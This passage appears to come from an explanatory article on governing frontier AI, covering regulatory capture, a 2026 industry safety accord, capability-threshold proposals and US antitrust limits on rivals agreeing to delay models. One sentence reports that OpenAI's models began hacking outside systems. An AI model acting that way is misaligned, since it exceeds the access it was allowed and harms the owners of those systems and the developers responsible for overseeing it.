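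The regulator could come to rely on the people it regulates. The US aviation authority lets employees of aircraft makers do part of its certification work, and congressional investigators criticised this arrangement after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, because developers can outbid it for the few people who understand frontier models. Large companies may also welcome expensive rules that keep out smaller competitors. Anthropic suggests sparing small developers unnecessary burdens, but it has already begun to follow much of what it proposes, so the rules would cost it less than they would cost many rivals.

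### Common rules and antitrust law

Developers could instead agree on rules among themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but Trump described it only as "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start". Basu notes that The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

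OpenAI has since proposed a more specific plan, in which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass. If rivals adopted the same rule and applied it consistently, each could hold back with less fear of falling behind.

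Antitrust law makes this difficult because it bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

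Rival companies that agree to delay AI models may not be able to defend the agreement under US antitrust law by citing safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The court held that an industry cannot justify such a restriction by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. A company can still decide on its own to hold back a model, and companies can lobby together for a law. The legal risk grows when they discuss which products to delay and for how long. A safety lead therefore can't simply phone a counterpart to ask whether the rival would wait too, though the answer would replace the guess about rivals' plans on which the marginal-risk argument depends.

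An antitrust exemption would allow that call, but it might also let the largest companies agree to slow down in ways that suited them. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could say, for example, that developers may share test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour but not launch dates or prices.

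The companies would presumably fund a joint standards body. It could block only the releases its members had agreed to let it block, and a member could leave. Capture is also a serious danger. In the 1980s, for example, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring packed a private fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to this conduct. AI companies with closed models could similarly write a standard that models with published weights could never meet, whether or not safety required it.

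A safer arrangement is for the companies to propose thresholds publicly and for a government agency to decide whether to adopt them. Each developer would then be following the law instead of an agreement with its rivals, and a safety lead who said no to a release would know that the same rule applied to competitors.
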